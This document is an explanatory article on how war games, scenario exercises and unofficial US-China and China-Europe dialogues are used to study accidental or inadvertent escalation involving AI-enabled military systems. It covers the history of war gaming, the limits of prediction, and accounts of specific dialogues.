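# War games and scenario exercises as a way to study dangerous AI-enabled conflict between great powers

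## What are war games, scenario exercises and unofficial dialogues?

A war game is an exercise in which people take the roles of decision-makers in a conflict, and their choices change what happens next. Armed forces have used war games for two centuries to train officers and to test plans before mistakes have serious consequences. More recently, officials, former officials and researchers have used them to study a possible crisis between great powers, above all the United States and China, in which both sides rely on artificial intelligence to monitor events, give advice and sometimes fire weapons. There are no past crises of this kind to study. Some of these games are held within governments or research institutes, and others at unofficial meetings between experts from the rival countries.

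### What counts as a war game

Defence ministries have no single agreed definition of a war game, but current definitions centre on the players' decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: people make decisions, something resists them (an opponent, scarce resources, bad information), and they have to deal with the consequences. American joint doctrine uses almost the same wording, according to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence set aside an older NATO definition because it covered any rule-bound simulation of a military operation and left out the players.

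A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scripted crisis, usually with few formal rules. "Scenario exercise" is a broader term for any structured discussion of an imagined course of events, whether or not anyone plays a role, and it includes both war games and tabletop exercises. People use these labels loosely. GAO reports that in the Pentagon "tabletop exercise" typically means a structured war game used to find gaps in military capabilities, while FEMA, the US disaster agency, treats tabletops and games as different things in its *Exercise Descriptions*. An organiser's label is therefore a poor guide to the kind of exercise, and one has to look at what the participants did.

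In the simplest tabletop exercise that FEMA describes, a facilitator presents an emergency, and the group talks through a list of problems and records its answers while the scenario stays constant. This is a scenario exercise but not a war game, because the participants' decisions don't change what happens next. If the subject were a naval clash, the next problem would be the same whether participants chose to fire or withdraw. The organisers may learn where their plans are weak, but nobody has to act in a situation that their own decisions created. Adding maps, flags and national teams would not make the exercise a war game if the script stayed fixed.

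A war game does not need dice or a computer, though. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts even a seminar in which players discuss their actions and the likely results, as long as they must then respond to those results. FEMA's more advanced tabletop exercise, in which messages alter the story and the facilitator works the players' decisions into it, may or may not be a war game, depending on how much those decisions affect what happens next.

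Software can make all the decisions in a computer simulation. Thousands of automated runs may produce useful data, but NATO Allied Command Transformation does not consider them a war game unless human players' choices drive them. The Naval Postgraduate School reproduces a definition by Peter Perla, an American expert on war games, that allows a single person to play against a computer controlling every other player. War games also use computer models for smaller tasks, such as estimating the losses from a missile exchange.

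A forecast estimates how likely an event is, whereas a war game produces one path through a crisis, and another group of players might take a different one. In the talk *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959), an MIT scholar who ran some of the early American games, called prediction the technique's "ultimate temerity". He argued that people are too contrary to simulate fully, and that Americans playing foreigners will not reliably think like them. He also reported that Japanese officials, gaming the coming attack on the United States in the summer of 1941, had anticipated some later American proposals with great accuracy. But one accurate game is little evidence of predictive power unless we also know how often other games were wrong. It is more defensible to hope that players will come across something that, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued, no analyst working alone could have put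 on a list.

Researchers who want firmer results sometimes use experimental war games, in which they run the same game many times, deliberately vary one feature and compare the outcomes. External validity, or how far the results hold outside the game, remains a problem.

### The parts of an exercise

Organisers everywhere follow a similar sequence, and a game that MIT held at Endicott House in autumn 1958 illustrates much of it. For three days, ten teams of senior scholars and officials played out a crisis that began with a coup against Poland's communist regime.

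Designing a game starts with its purpose. A sponsor, usually the office that pays for the game, brings a problem, and NATO Allied Command Transformation advises designers not to proceed until they have one. Some games are meant to give the players experience, others to give the sponsor information. Bloomfield's team aimed only to learn about gaming itself. A sponsor's wishes can also spoil a game, for instance when the designers make the opponent so weak that the friendly side is almost certain to win.

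The scenario is the background story of where and when the crisis happens, how it came about and what each side controls. Bloomfield preferred to hide the problem from players until the start and then reveal it through invented press dispatches, so that they would learn of the crisis much as officials do. The scenario limits what can happen in the game. He observed that the game may be over in five minutes if one side has no real alternative to using its strategic forces. Yet banning military action would defeat much of the purpose of the game.

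Players form teams that represent governments or parts of a government, while facilitators keep time and analysts take notes. The Endicott House organisers expected the Polish crisis to reach the United Nations, so they added teams for groups of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The adversary team is often less free than it looks, because the game's director may restrict it to serve the exercise's objectives. Bloomfield wanted each team to write down, before play, its goals, its reading of the situation and how it expected events to unfold.

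A move is whatever a team decides to do in its turn, such as sending a message, shifting troops or launching a strike. Turns may last minutes in a game with rigid rules and days in a complex strategic one, and an hour of play can represent a week or a month. Between moves, the organisers introduce new information or events, called injects. Early games at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, had a "nature" team that created new crises when play slowed. In one MIT game, the staff produced a nightly newspaper, the *Weltbild*, with imitations of famous columnists.

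Someone must then decide what the moves lead to, a step called adjudication. If a team orders an attack on a satellite, an expert panel can judge whether it works, the players can debate until they agree, a computer model can supply the odds, or a rulebook can fix the result in advance. RAND's umpires ruled on whether written moves were plausible before the teams carried them out. The organisers' own beliefs about war directly shape the story at this stage, so readers need the adjudicators' reasoning as well as their decisions to judge a game.

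Afterwards the participants hold a debrief, often called a hot-wash, where they can compare what they expected with what they did. NATO Allied Command Transformation also recommends a written survey, because forceful speakers, and native speakers in multinational teams, dominate discussions. A good final report explains what happened, why it mattered and how far the game's design might have shaped it. According to GAO, sponsors can use the results as they please. American military games are also usually classified, so outsiders see only a selection.

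### From Kriegsspiel to crisis games

The modern war game began in Prussia. An officer named von Reisswitz and his son devised a *Kriegsspiel* (German for "war game") of battlefield manoeuvre, and in 1824 the chief of the general staff, General von Müffling, introduced it to the army after seeing it demonstrated. The opposing players sat in separate rooms while an umpire worked in a third. Early versions followed elaborate rulebooks. After 1870, a "free" form let the umpire decide from experience, precedent and argument, according to Wargame Developments' *Types of Wargame*.

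Other armies copied the technique. In 1905 the British general J. M. Grierson spent five months gaming a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had allowed seven days to ship the army across the Channel, but in the game it took 34. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the result led Britain to rework its mobilisation plans. Games that combined military and political questions came later. Bloomfield traced them to Germany in the early 1930s, where officers played alongside politicians, businessmen and representatives of the propaganda ministry. One problem the players faced was how to deal with Poland without provoking France, Czechoslovakia or the League of Nations.

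Nuclear weapons made such games more urgent, and in the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". John Emery's archival history, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), compares them. The mathematicians wanted a model with numerical payoffs. Their players used nuclear weapons several times, and in one game the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs and a fictional Middle Eastern power then occupied them both. The social scientists relied on realistic roles and free play, and their players never used nuclear weapons. One of the social scientists, W. P. Davison, recalled that people who had advocated bold policies in print became extremely cautious when they had to make the decisions.

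Emery attributes the different results to the realism of the social scientists' game, which made players feel the weight of what they were doing. That may be right, but the games also differed in their rules, players and assumptions about the world, so realism is only one possible explanation. Either way, it is troubling that two groups in the same building gamed the same rivalry and got opposite answers about nuclear war.

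The social scientists' model was the one that spread. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) described five years of work on it at RAND and recommended it for teaching, for testing a strategy before using it, and for finding questions that need research. MIT and the State Department adopted it. From 1962 to 1967 the Pentagon ran the Sigma games on Vietnam, whose players included the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the air force general Curtis LeMay. According to War on the Rocks, the games indicated that strategic bombing alone would not win the war. The United States still began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965.

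### Official and unofficial talks

In all those games, colleagues play both sides. People from rival countries can also explore a crisis together, in meetings that diplomats classify by who attends. Track 1 meetings are official talks. In Track 1.5 meetings, officials take part in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track 2 meetings are for non-officials, such as scholars and former officials.

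Deniability is the most obvious advantage of unofficial dialogues. A retired admiral can suggest a limit on uncrewed submarines without committing any government. Officials can take up the idea if it is well received, or truthfully say that the government never proposed it if it is not. However, participants cannot promise anything on their governments' behalf.

Unofficial groups can also take their time. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) draws on years of running such meetings. In the early rounds the two sides misunderstood each other, partly because Chinese experts took "deterrence" to mean blackmail. They went back and defined their terms, and it took several years before they could discuss the issues themselves. The meetings also gained expertise over time as more senior and more varied participants joined, including Chinese officers who dealt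 with nuclear weapons.

Scenarios help by giving participants a problem to solve, when it would be easier to restate their positions. Santoro saw little problem-solving in the nuclear dialogues except, occasionally, at tabletop exercises. Participants often hope to come away with an idea for a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, a hotline or an agreed rule of conduct that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other. Santoro thinks it is impossible to know whether those dialogues ever changed an official's mind.

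### AI-enabled systems and unintended escalation

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor, command system or decision aid that relies on AI for part of its function. A sensor might be a string of underwater microphones whose software picks out a submarine from the noise. A decision aid might rank possible targets for a commander. A weapon might be a drone that circles over an area, recognises a radar vehicle and dives into it. The drone attracts the most attention, but a false report from the microphones can also lead a person to order a strike. Some exercises are set further in the future and involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though organisers define it in different ways.

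Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a ship's missile defence system reports an incoming object, but an officer must approve each launch. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while an officer supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, it fires without approval or supervision. American experts in one US-Chinese dialogue compiled a glossary, published by Brookings (2024), that calls a weapon "autonomous" if it can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This definition follows the Pentagon's and covers both of the last two settings, since it includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

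A person in the loop does not necessarily have control. Under the same glossary, "meaningful human control" also requires an informed and conscious decision, enough knowledge of the target and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. An officer who has four seconds to decide and sees only a blinking icon is in the loop but has very little meaningful control.

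A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or scope past a line that one of the parties considers significant. Accidental escalation comes from an event that no leader ordered. For example, an uncrewed patrol boat might malfunction, mistake a fishing vessel for a threat and open fire. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know mattered to the other side. A president might order the jamming of a satellite to blind enemy ships, unaware that the rival also needs it for warning of a nuclear attack. Brookings covers both in a single entry, "unintentional escalation", but the remedies differ. Better testing and a reliable off switch might have stopped the patrol boat, but they would not have prevented the satellite jamming, because the equipment worked as intended and the president lacked information that only the rival could supply.

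AI makes some cases hard to classify. For example, a leader might send out drones with permission to return fire, and they might do so where the rival treats any shot as the start of a war. "Inadvertent" seems the better word here, because nobody ordered that particular shot, but the drones didn't malfunction and the leader chose the rule they followed. The rival's commander sees only the shot and can't tell it from a malfunction or an ordered attack.

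## What can an imagined crisis show if it cannot predict?

Nobody can say how likely it is that a shot which no leader ordered would start a war between great powers. Many of the people who run exercises about such crises accept this and defend the exercises on other grounds. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. No crisis between major powers has yet turned on the behaviour of AI-enabled military systems.
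2. Without a record of such crises, nobody can estimate how probable they are.
3. Playing out an imagined crisis can still show that a path to war is possible, expose assumptions that people did not know they were making, and turn up options that nobody had considered.
4. Exercises are therefore worth holding even if they predict nothing.

We have some evidence about the parts of such a crisis. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists technical failures that researchers have observed in experiments with advanced models. It warns that in military use these failures could lead to misidentified targets or to advice that unintentionally escalates a conflict. But experiments on software can't measure how many bad recommendations would grow into crises, because that depends on what officers and presidents do with them.

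The second premise is too strong. Forecasters often give probabilities for unique events, and we can score their forecasts if the questions are precise and the answers arrive soon. The political scientist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years doing this with experts' predictions. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes him and J. Peter Scoblic arguing that scenarios often give "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts give too narrow a one. A forecaster could give odds on a collision between two uncrewed vessels this year, and over many such questions we would learn whether to trust her. No comparable test exists for the odds of an AI-driven war. The argument needs only the weaker premise that people can state a probability for such a war but nobody can yet check it.

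### What play adds to analysis

One example is enough to show that something is possible. Suppose a planner believes that no sensible government would retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed ship, and then a team of experienced officials retaliates for such a loss in a game. The planner may answer that the players had nothing real at stake, but he can no longer treat his belief as obvious. However, even a hundred games that ended peacefully would not show that war is impossible.

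A scenario exercise can quickly expose hidden assumptions. In a workshop on an imagined Taiwan crisis, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered experts an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more, and the workshop suggested that leaders might lose time weighing and authenticating what the AI produced. Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's deputy secretary, had argued the year before that AI can speed up commanders' decisions, which is natural to believe if one assumes that faster advice leads to faster decisions.

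An analyst could have reached that conclusion at a desk. In a 1987 essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), Schelling conceded that the same is true of most of what games produce. Games hold people's attention, he wrote, and let them try out policies they would not yet propose seriously. A player cast as a Russian leader can mock his own government's policies with little risk. But these benefits don't explain why ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same insights. Schelling thought only one quality of games does, and he called it an impossibility theorem: however rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

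An opponent in a game can supply what is missing from the list. Schelling therefore insisted, in a 1964 exchange at RAND summarised by the gaming blog A Horse of Peas (2007), that a game needs at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Without that separation, they can't really misunderstand each other. He compared a signal between rivals to a face hidden in a drawing. The person who drew it can't judge how hard it is to find, because he can't stop seeing it. Similarly, a Chinese team that sends drones to circle an American destroyer as a warning can't tell from its own order whether the Americans will take the drones for an attack.

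The theorem shows that everyone's list has gaps, but not that a game will fill them with anything important. Two teams from the same profession may share blind spots, and a hostile reader of a written plan may find a gap that both teams miss.

In *Wargaming and analysis*, Perla (2007) distinguishes games from analysis by the role of human decisions. He recalls playing a chess-like game called InfoChess in which his side knew that at least one opponent was a serious, rated chess player. They guessed that he would play it like chess, attacked in an unconventional way and won in three or four moves. Their advantage came from knowing the opponent, which they couldn't have learned by studying the pieces. Perla also acknowledges that games aren't real and can't be repeated exactly, because players learn something from playing. He recommends games for rare events with enormous effects, which call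 for "preparation, not prediction".

Perla warns that games built on detailed simulation tend to model the future on the past. This is a problem for studying AI, which has so little military history to draw on. He prefers designs that immerse players in a story or reduce the crisis to a few hard choices, but he admits that the designer's story might constrain players just as much as a simulation would.

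By 2017 Peter Perla had changed his mind about whether war games can predict. *Perla On Dupuy* (Woodford, 2018) reproduces his account of a conversation in the early 1990s with Trevor Dupuy, who believed that they could. Perla objected that people can't even predict the Super Bowl, and Dupuy replied, "Well, if that is true, what are we doing?" Perla's stock answer at the time was that games develop insights, identify issues and raise questions. In 2017 he described his younger self as dogmatic, and *Peter Perla on Prediction* (The Dupuy Institute, 2019) reports his later view that games help people make "more accurate predictions".

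Dupuy had a point. If two navies set up a hotline because of a game, somebody has predicted that officers will answer it and believe what they hear. An exercise can be purely exploratory during play, but any recommendation drawn from it includes a forecast that some action will make some outcome less likely, and the game alone cannot establish that forecast.

The historical record on prediction is mixed. In the Pentagon's Sigma games on Vietnam, the findings stayed remarkably consistent as players and designs changed, according to War on the Rocks. In 1962 the team playing the communist side said it meant to win even if that took years, and the game's lesson was that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time. RAND's SAFE games, also from 1962, did worse, though RAND had played them for orientation and not to forecast. Brown and Paxson (1975), in *A Retrospective Look at Some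 Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, compared the American and Soviet forces that players had planned for the next ten years with those the two countries built. They traced the differences mainly to unforeseen changes in policy and technology. An exercise about AI weapons is closer in this respect to SAFE than to Sigma, whose players were gaming a conflict already under way.

### Sisson's four phases

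Mapping how a crisis would unfold may help even if no one can give the odds of one. Melanie Sisson attempts this in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, for an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. She divides an "AI-powered military crisis" into four phases.

Initiation is the source of the trouble, which may be a technical failure or the way a government uses the technology. A technical failure may be an error in the AI model that engineers can identify, an error they can't identify because the model is a black box, or a signal distorted by something in the natural world. Sisson divides government uses into four types, according to whether the act disrupts the function of something or destroys it, and whether the act is deliberate or is accidental or unauthorised.

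The action is what the AI-enabled system then does, and it is the first thing other states can observe. The effect is the harm to civilians, infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment. The response is what the injured state does about that harm. It may try to limit the damage at home, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate more widely.

Suppose the software on an American patrol craft mislabels a Chinese research ship as a missile boat, and the craft fires. The mislabelling is the initiation, the shot is the action, the deaths on the research ship are the effect, and China's decision to sink the craft is the response. If China responds with its own AI-enabled systems, they may also fail or provoke, and the four phases can begin again. Sisson therefore wants rules that make initiation less common, which she calls governance, and arrangements that limit the consequences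 once a crisis has begun, which she calls preparedness.

Her model also helps in interpreting the results of an exercise. Organisers usually write the first three phases, in which the software fails, the craft fires and people die. The players decide only how to respond. Such a game may therefore give some evidence of what people do after being told that the software has failed, but it gives none that the software would fail in that way.

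### Ranking dangers without reliable odds

Governments can't prepare for everything, so they need some way to decide which dangers come first. The usual method, the first of three that Sisson describes, defines risk as probability multiplied by seriousness. The following figures are invented to illustrate the method. "Harm" is in arbitrary units, and the probabilities are for a single crisis.

| Danger | Probability | Harm | Risk score |
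|---|---|---|---|
| A system misidentifies a ship | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| AI interferes with nuclear command | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| The same interference, with its probability cut tenfold | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

With the original figures, interference with nuclear command scores five times as high as the misidentified ship. If the probability of interference is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the ship scores twice as high. The two scores are equal at a probability of 1 in 5,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the true probability is below that point, one would need about 15,000 comparable crises without interference. No crises of the relevant kind have occurred. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about the probability therefore have no data to settle the matter, even though the ranking depends on which of them is right. The harm figures matter just as much, since a nuclear harm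 of 100 instead of 1,000 would also reverse the original order.

Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate these probabilities. Her second method avoids them by counting the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system (surveillance, command and control, cyber operations and so on) could set off a crisis. Kinds with more such scenarios get more weight. She notes that the count will be incomplete because, by Schelling's theorem, nobody can foresee every scenario. The count is also somewhat arbitrary, since one team might list a ship misidentified in fog and a ship misidentified at night as two scenarios, while another lists them as one.

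The third method ranks systems by maturity, or how soon each will be ready for military use. This also relies on predictions, but they are about the pace of product development, and people can revise them as news comes in. With any of the methods, states may choose to weigh the severity of the harm as well. Sisson sees no basis for trusting one method more than the others.

Sun Chenghao, commenting on Sisson's model as a member of the Chinese delegation, is more willing to choose. Sun finds the risk formula attractive but unusable, because too little data exists on real failures of military AI, and considers scenario-based simulations more feasible but always incomplete. Ranking technologies by maturity is perhaps the most practical method in Sun's view, since it directs attention to systems about to enter service, but an "immature" technology may advance suddenly. Sun therefore proposes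 a hybrid, in which governments deal first with mature, near-term applications and keep watching the emerging ones. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how much attention to give a distant danger that could do very great harm, which was the hard part of the example above.

Sun also argues that the model needs finer technical distinctions, particularly between errors that people can understand and errors that they can't, and more attention to politics. Sun thinks crises seldom come from a machine failure alone and more often involve several parties misreading one another. Xiao (2025), in a separate comment in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, extends this point by connecting the missing probabilities to the security dilemma, in which states that arm to protect themselves make one another less secure because none can be sure of the others' intentions. If that is right,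 better records of software failures would fill only part of the gap. Xiao still thinks that drawing up a ranking together would be a good way for the two countries to start talking.

In her reply, Sisson accepts that the model covers neither the technical detail nor the politics, and says that its goal is "not to prove or to predict" but to be useful. She built it to discourage descriptions of events, "actual and imagined", and to turn the conversation towards the concepts and values behind leaders' decisions, which makes her awkward to cite in support of war games. Much of the existing discussion strikes her as too technical for policymakers, or so abstract that it becomes circular. Her objection to stories has some force, since two delegations can spend a day arguing over whether a particular collision is realistic. But her second method relies on counting imagined events, and her response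 phase depends on human choices. A good diagram can help organisers decide which crises to play, but people still have to play them to supply those choices.

### Do vivid crises distort priorities?

It is easy to show that something is possible, because a competent writer can make almost any disaster look reachable by starting from it and working backwards. H. A. DeWeerd, a scenario expert at RAND, observed in 1974 that designers often choose the crisis they want and then fill in a history that leads to it (A Horse of Peas, *DeWeerd*, 2007).

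Robert Levine, Schelling's opponent in the 1964 exchange, had a more serious worry. As A Horse of Peas summarises it, players come to see the scenario they played as more real than all the possibilities they did not explore, and they begin to mistake the plausible for the probable. Levine also expected readers to treat a game's result as a confirmed conclusion about policy wherever its wording allowed. In the invented figures above, an exercise that made nuclear interference seem ten times likelier would move it from the bottom of the ranking back to the top, even though no one had learned anything about nuclear command.

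Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had undergraduates imagine Jimmy Carter winning the presidential election. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, count this among several experiments in which outcomes seemed more probable after people imagined or explained them. In another, people who imagined being arrested for a crime believed more strongly that it could happen to them. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. By the same logic, an event that people struggle to picture may seem less likely after they try. An exercise could therefore distort priorities by leading players to overestimate the risk of a drone firing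 on a ship and underestimate the risk of an obscure software fault that they can't picture.

Later work casts doubt on how general the effect is. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, randomly assigned people either to imagine themselves in a specific future flood or spell of extreme temperature, or to think about such events in general terms. The vivid, personal version did not raise perceived risk. Their earlier experiment on terrorist attacks also found no effect, even compared with a group that did no such exercise, though such attacks may already be so vivid that a little more imagining adds nothing. Both experiments used brief tasks for individuals, whereas a war game can occupy a team for days.

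Tetlock's work is closer to the case because he studied political experts. When Quebec was considering independence, he asked some of them how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then had them consider many detailed paths involving elections, a referendum and economic downturns. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average. Those of the open-minded experts whom Tetlock called "foxes", normally his best forecasters, reached 2.09. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, their accuracy fell to the level of the dogmatic "hedgehogs". The excess grew with more detail, and LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that it was greater for experts than for less specialised professionals, and greater for scenarios of change than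 for those in which things stayed the same.

This is uncomfortable because organisers try to recruit well-informed, open-minded people and ask them to imagine a detailed break with the past. Exercises may still be useful, since Tetlock's experts went wrong when they turned stories into numbers, and most war games don't require players to give any. But Levine argued that people will draw conclusions about likelihood even when nobody asks them to.

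William Jones, the third participant in the RAND exchange, replied that one can build a perfectly plausible scenario from today's newspapers by adding only tomorrow's equipment, and that there were worse methods, such as refighting the last war. That defence works better for a game about a lasting quarrel than for one about AI, where tomorrow's equipment is the main uncertainty. But he was right that the alternative can be worse, because officials who give up scenarios will fall back on whatever crisis they remember best. People may also need a story before they can act. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* argues that, however good the formal estimates are, a future doesn't guide what people do until they can picture it and tell it as a connected sequence.

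Levine's worry is most damaging when the organisers wrote the dangerous path, and much less so when players chose it to the organisers' surprise. If a report lists every development the organisers introduced during the game, readers can tell which happened.

Another remedy is to have forecasters check the scenarios. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman) proposes identifying the forces behind each scenario and the early signs that it is coming, then turning those signs into questions with definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities, and the organisers revise the scenario as the answers come in. For an AI crisis, a question might be whether a navy will let uncrewed vessels fire without approval by a certain date. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) also presents forecasting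 as an addition to scenario planning, not a replacement. Neither approach would produce a trustworthy figure for nuclear interference, but officials would at least learn whether the world was moving towards the crisis they had played. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the programme behind the integrated method, has since closed.

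## How do rival countries' experts use scenarios in unofficial talks?

When all the players in a game come from one country, some of them have to pretend to be the adversary. In unofficial talks between rivals, the adversary's own experts are in the room and can object when someone gets them wrong. But those experts also have to consider how their own government will react, so organisers first have to persuade them to play. Four series of talks are documented in enough detail to compare. Nearly all the accounts come from people who organised or attended the meetings, and Americans have said much more than anyone else.

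### Getting past the talking points

The oldest series was a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons between American and Chinese scholars, retired officers and serving officials. They met from 2004 to 2019, usually twice a year, in Beijing and Hawaii. The organisers faced most of the problems that groups discussing AI have since had to solve. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) assess the dialogue in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Both attended many rounds, and Santoro helped to organise them.

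Santoro and Gromoll report that in the first years, Chinese participants arrived with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points". Each side got into the habit of reciting its position on Taiwan and moving on. It took three to five years for the regular participants to trust one another enough to say more, and eventually members of the Chinese delegation began to disagree with each other in front of the Americans. Santoro and Gromoll found small groups and tabletop exercises "especially useful in getting the Chinese to speak more freely". They thought role-play made it easier to discuss each side's motives and moves.

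This is the judgement of two experienced people, and the effect of the games is hard to separate from that of the participants getting to know each other. The frankness also had limits. The Chinese side at first vetoed escalation and crisis management as topics. Even after both sides agreed that a nuclear crisis was worth studying, the Chinese were generally more withdrawn when these subjects came up. Still, the exercises produced a rare discussion of how putting nuclear forces on alert can give the other side a reason to strike first.

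The two sides had agreed that they could talk more freely if the exercises involved fictitious powers, or other nuclear states such as India and Pakistan. An exercise about North Korea, in which the Chinese team represented China, shows the difficulty they were trying to avoid. When someone asked the team at a critical point what China would do, it asked what the United States would recommend. Chinese participants later explained in confidence that Beijing would have trouble with Pyongyang if the North Koreans learned it was discussing their collapse with Americans. They also said that any American intervention would have to be limited, as in the 1991 Gulf War, and could not aim at regime change. That was probably the most valuable thing the Americans learned from the exercise, and it seems to have come out after play had stopped.

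Ordinary discussion could be just as revealing as a game. Some Chinese participants reasoned that destroying American satellites early would calm a conflict, because American forces depend on them and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such strikes would be highly escalatory and in some circumstances could even warrant a nuclear response, and the Chinese seemed incredulous. This disagreement could lead to inadvertent escalation, and Santoro and Gromoll do not credit a game with revealing it.

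The American side suspended the dialogue in 2019. The dialogue was mainly meant to lead to official talks, but Beijing kept declining them, and Chinese participants had begun to argue that they were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. The Chinese side then failed to host the Beijing rounds of 2018 and 2019 and sent more junior people to Hawaii. The dialogue's success may have made it easier for Beijing to refuse official talks, though the exercises themselves did not cause the break. Some of this work has resumed in other forms. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* lists a grant for US-Chinese nuclear talks run by the Pacific Forum, the Hawaiian institute behind most of the earlier rounds, and in 2025 Founders Pledge funded a new dialogue that includes Russia.

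### An accident that nobody would believe

In May 2024, while American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva, a less official group met in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* draws on interviews with two American participants: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who did not want to be named.

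DefenseScoop did not identify the organisers, but they were almost certainly INHR, which is registered in the United States and has a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* describes a working group on AI and biology that their dialogue convened in Thailand that same month, and DefenseScoop's interviewees said their next theme was chemical and biological weapons. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025) traces its dialogue to 2018, about when the unnamed official says the group took up AI. In Thailand, the group also hoped to finish guidelines on testing military AI, and CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) announced such guidelines that December. An earlier stage of the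 work probably took place under the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva mediation organisation that convened two years of talks on a draft code of conduct. INHR and CNAS call their dialogue trilateral because a third delegation brings in Europeans, Indians, Russians and others.

The unnamed official described a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. Part of the exercise was to show that nobody had intended this and that an algorithm had gone wrong. The participants quickly recognised that in relations as tense as those between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side".

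A government whose weapon has malfunctioned will call it an accident, but so will most governments that fired on purpose and want to avoid retaliation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the injured side thinks the shot is three times as likely to have been deliberate as accidental, and that an innocent government always claims an accident while a guilty one does so nine times out of ten. Hearing the claim then lowers the probability of a deliberate attack only from 75 to 73 per cent. If the accused government instead produced test records that an innocent government could always supply and a guilty one could supply only one time in ten, the probability would fall to 23 per cent. The participants concluded roughly the same thing, that a country can't prove it killed someone by mistake without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency.

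The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had wanted to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would need to go into detail. This is one American's recollection of what Chinese colleagues learned, and the organisers had chosen their scenarios to make this point, so the role-play was more a demonstration than a discovery. But at least one prominent Chinese expert shares the underlying worry. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent, and that the ambiguity could itself be destabilising in a crisis.

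Discussing details also caused friction. At one meeting on acceptable error rates, a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he could really accept a 25% risk of an accident. He responded by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The official who told the story thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but the exchange was contentious.

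The disputed percentage was also undefined, so two delegations could agree on a figure while meaning different things by it. If 75 per cent is the chance that a single use passes without an accident, ten independent uses would all go safely only about 6 per cent of the time. If it is the chance that a weapon goes through its whole service life without an accident, the standard is much stricter, though still alarming.

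The group then discussed what should happen after an accident. The official doubted that China or the United States would let the other's investigators examine its weapon, so each side would need some other reason to believe that the other had found and fixed the fault before using the weapon again. The resulting text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), leaves governments to decide whether anyone from outside the country should take part in an investigation.

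### Misidentified ships and responsibility on land

The China-Europe talks used similar accidents to examine where the failure occurred and who should be held responsible. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings in 2024 and 2025, with experts from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organisations. According to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group first sorted risks into categories, then discussed scenarios. These were case analyses, and nothing in the published summary suggests that participants' choices changed later events, so they were scenario exercises but probably not war games.

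In the maritime scenario, software that advises commanders misidentifies civilian vessels. The experts considered poor or biased training data and the difficulties of automated decision-making as possible causes. They also noted that agencies and countries have no standard way of communicating when such an incident occurs. This last gap is the most interesting because better software would not close it. Even a coastguard that recognises its mistake within minutes needs to know whom to contact.

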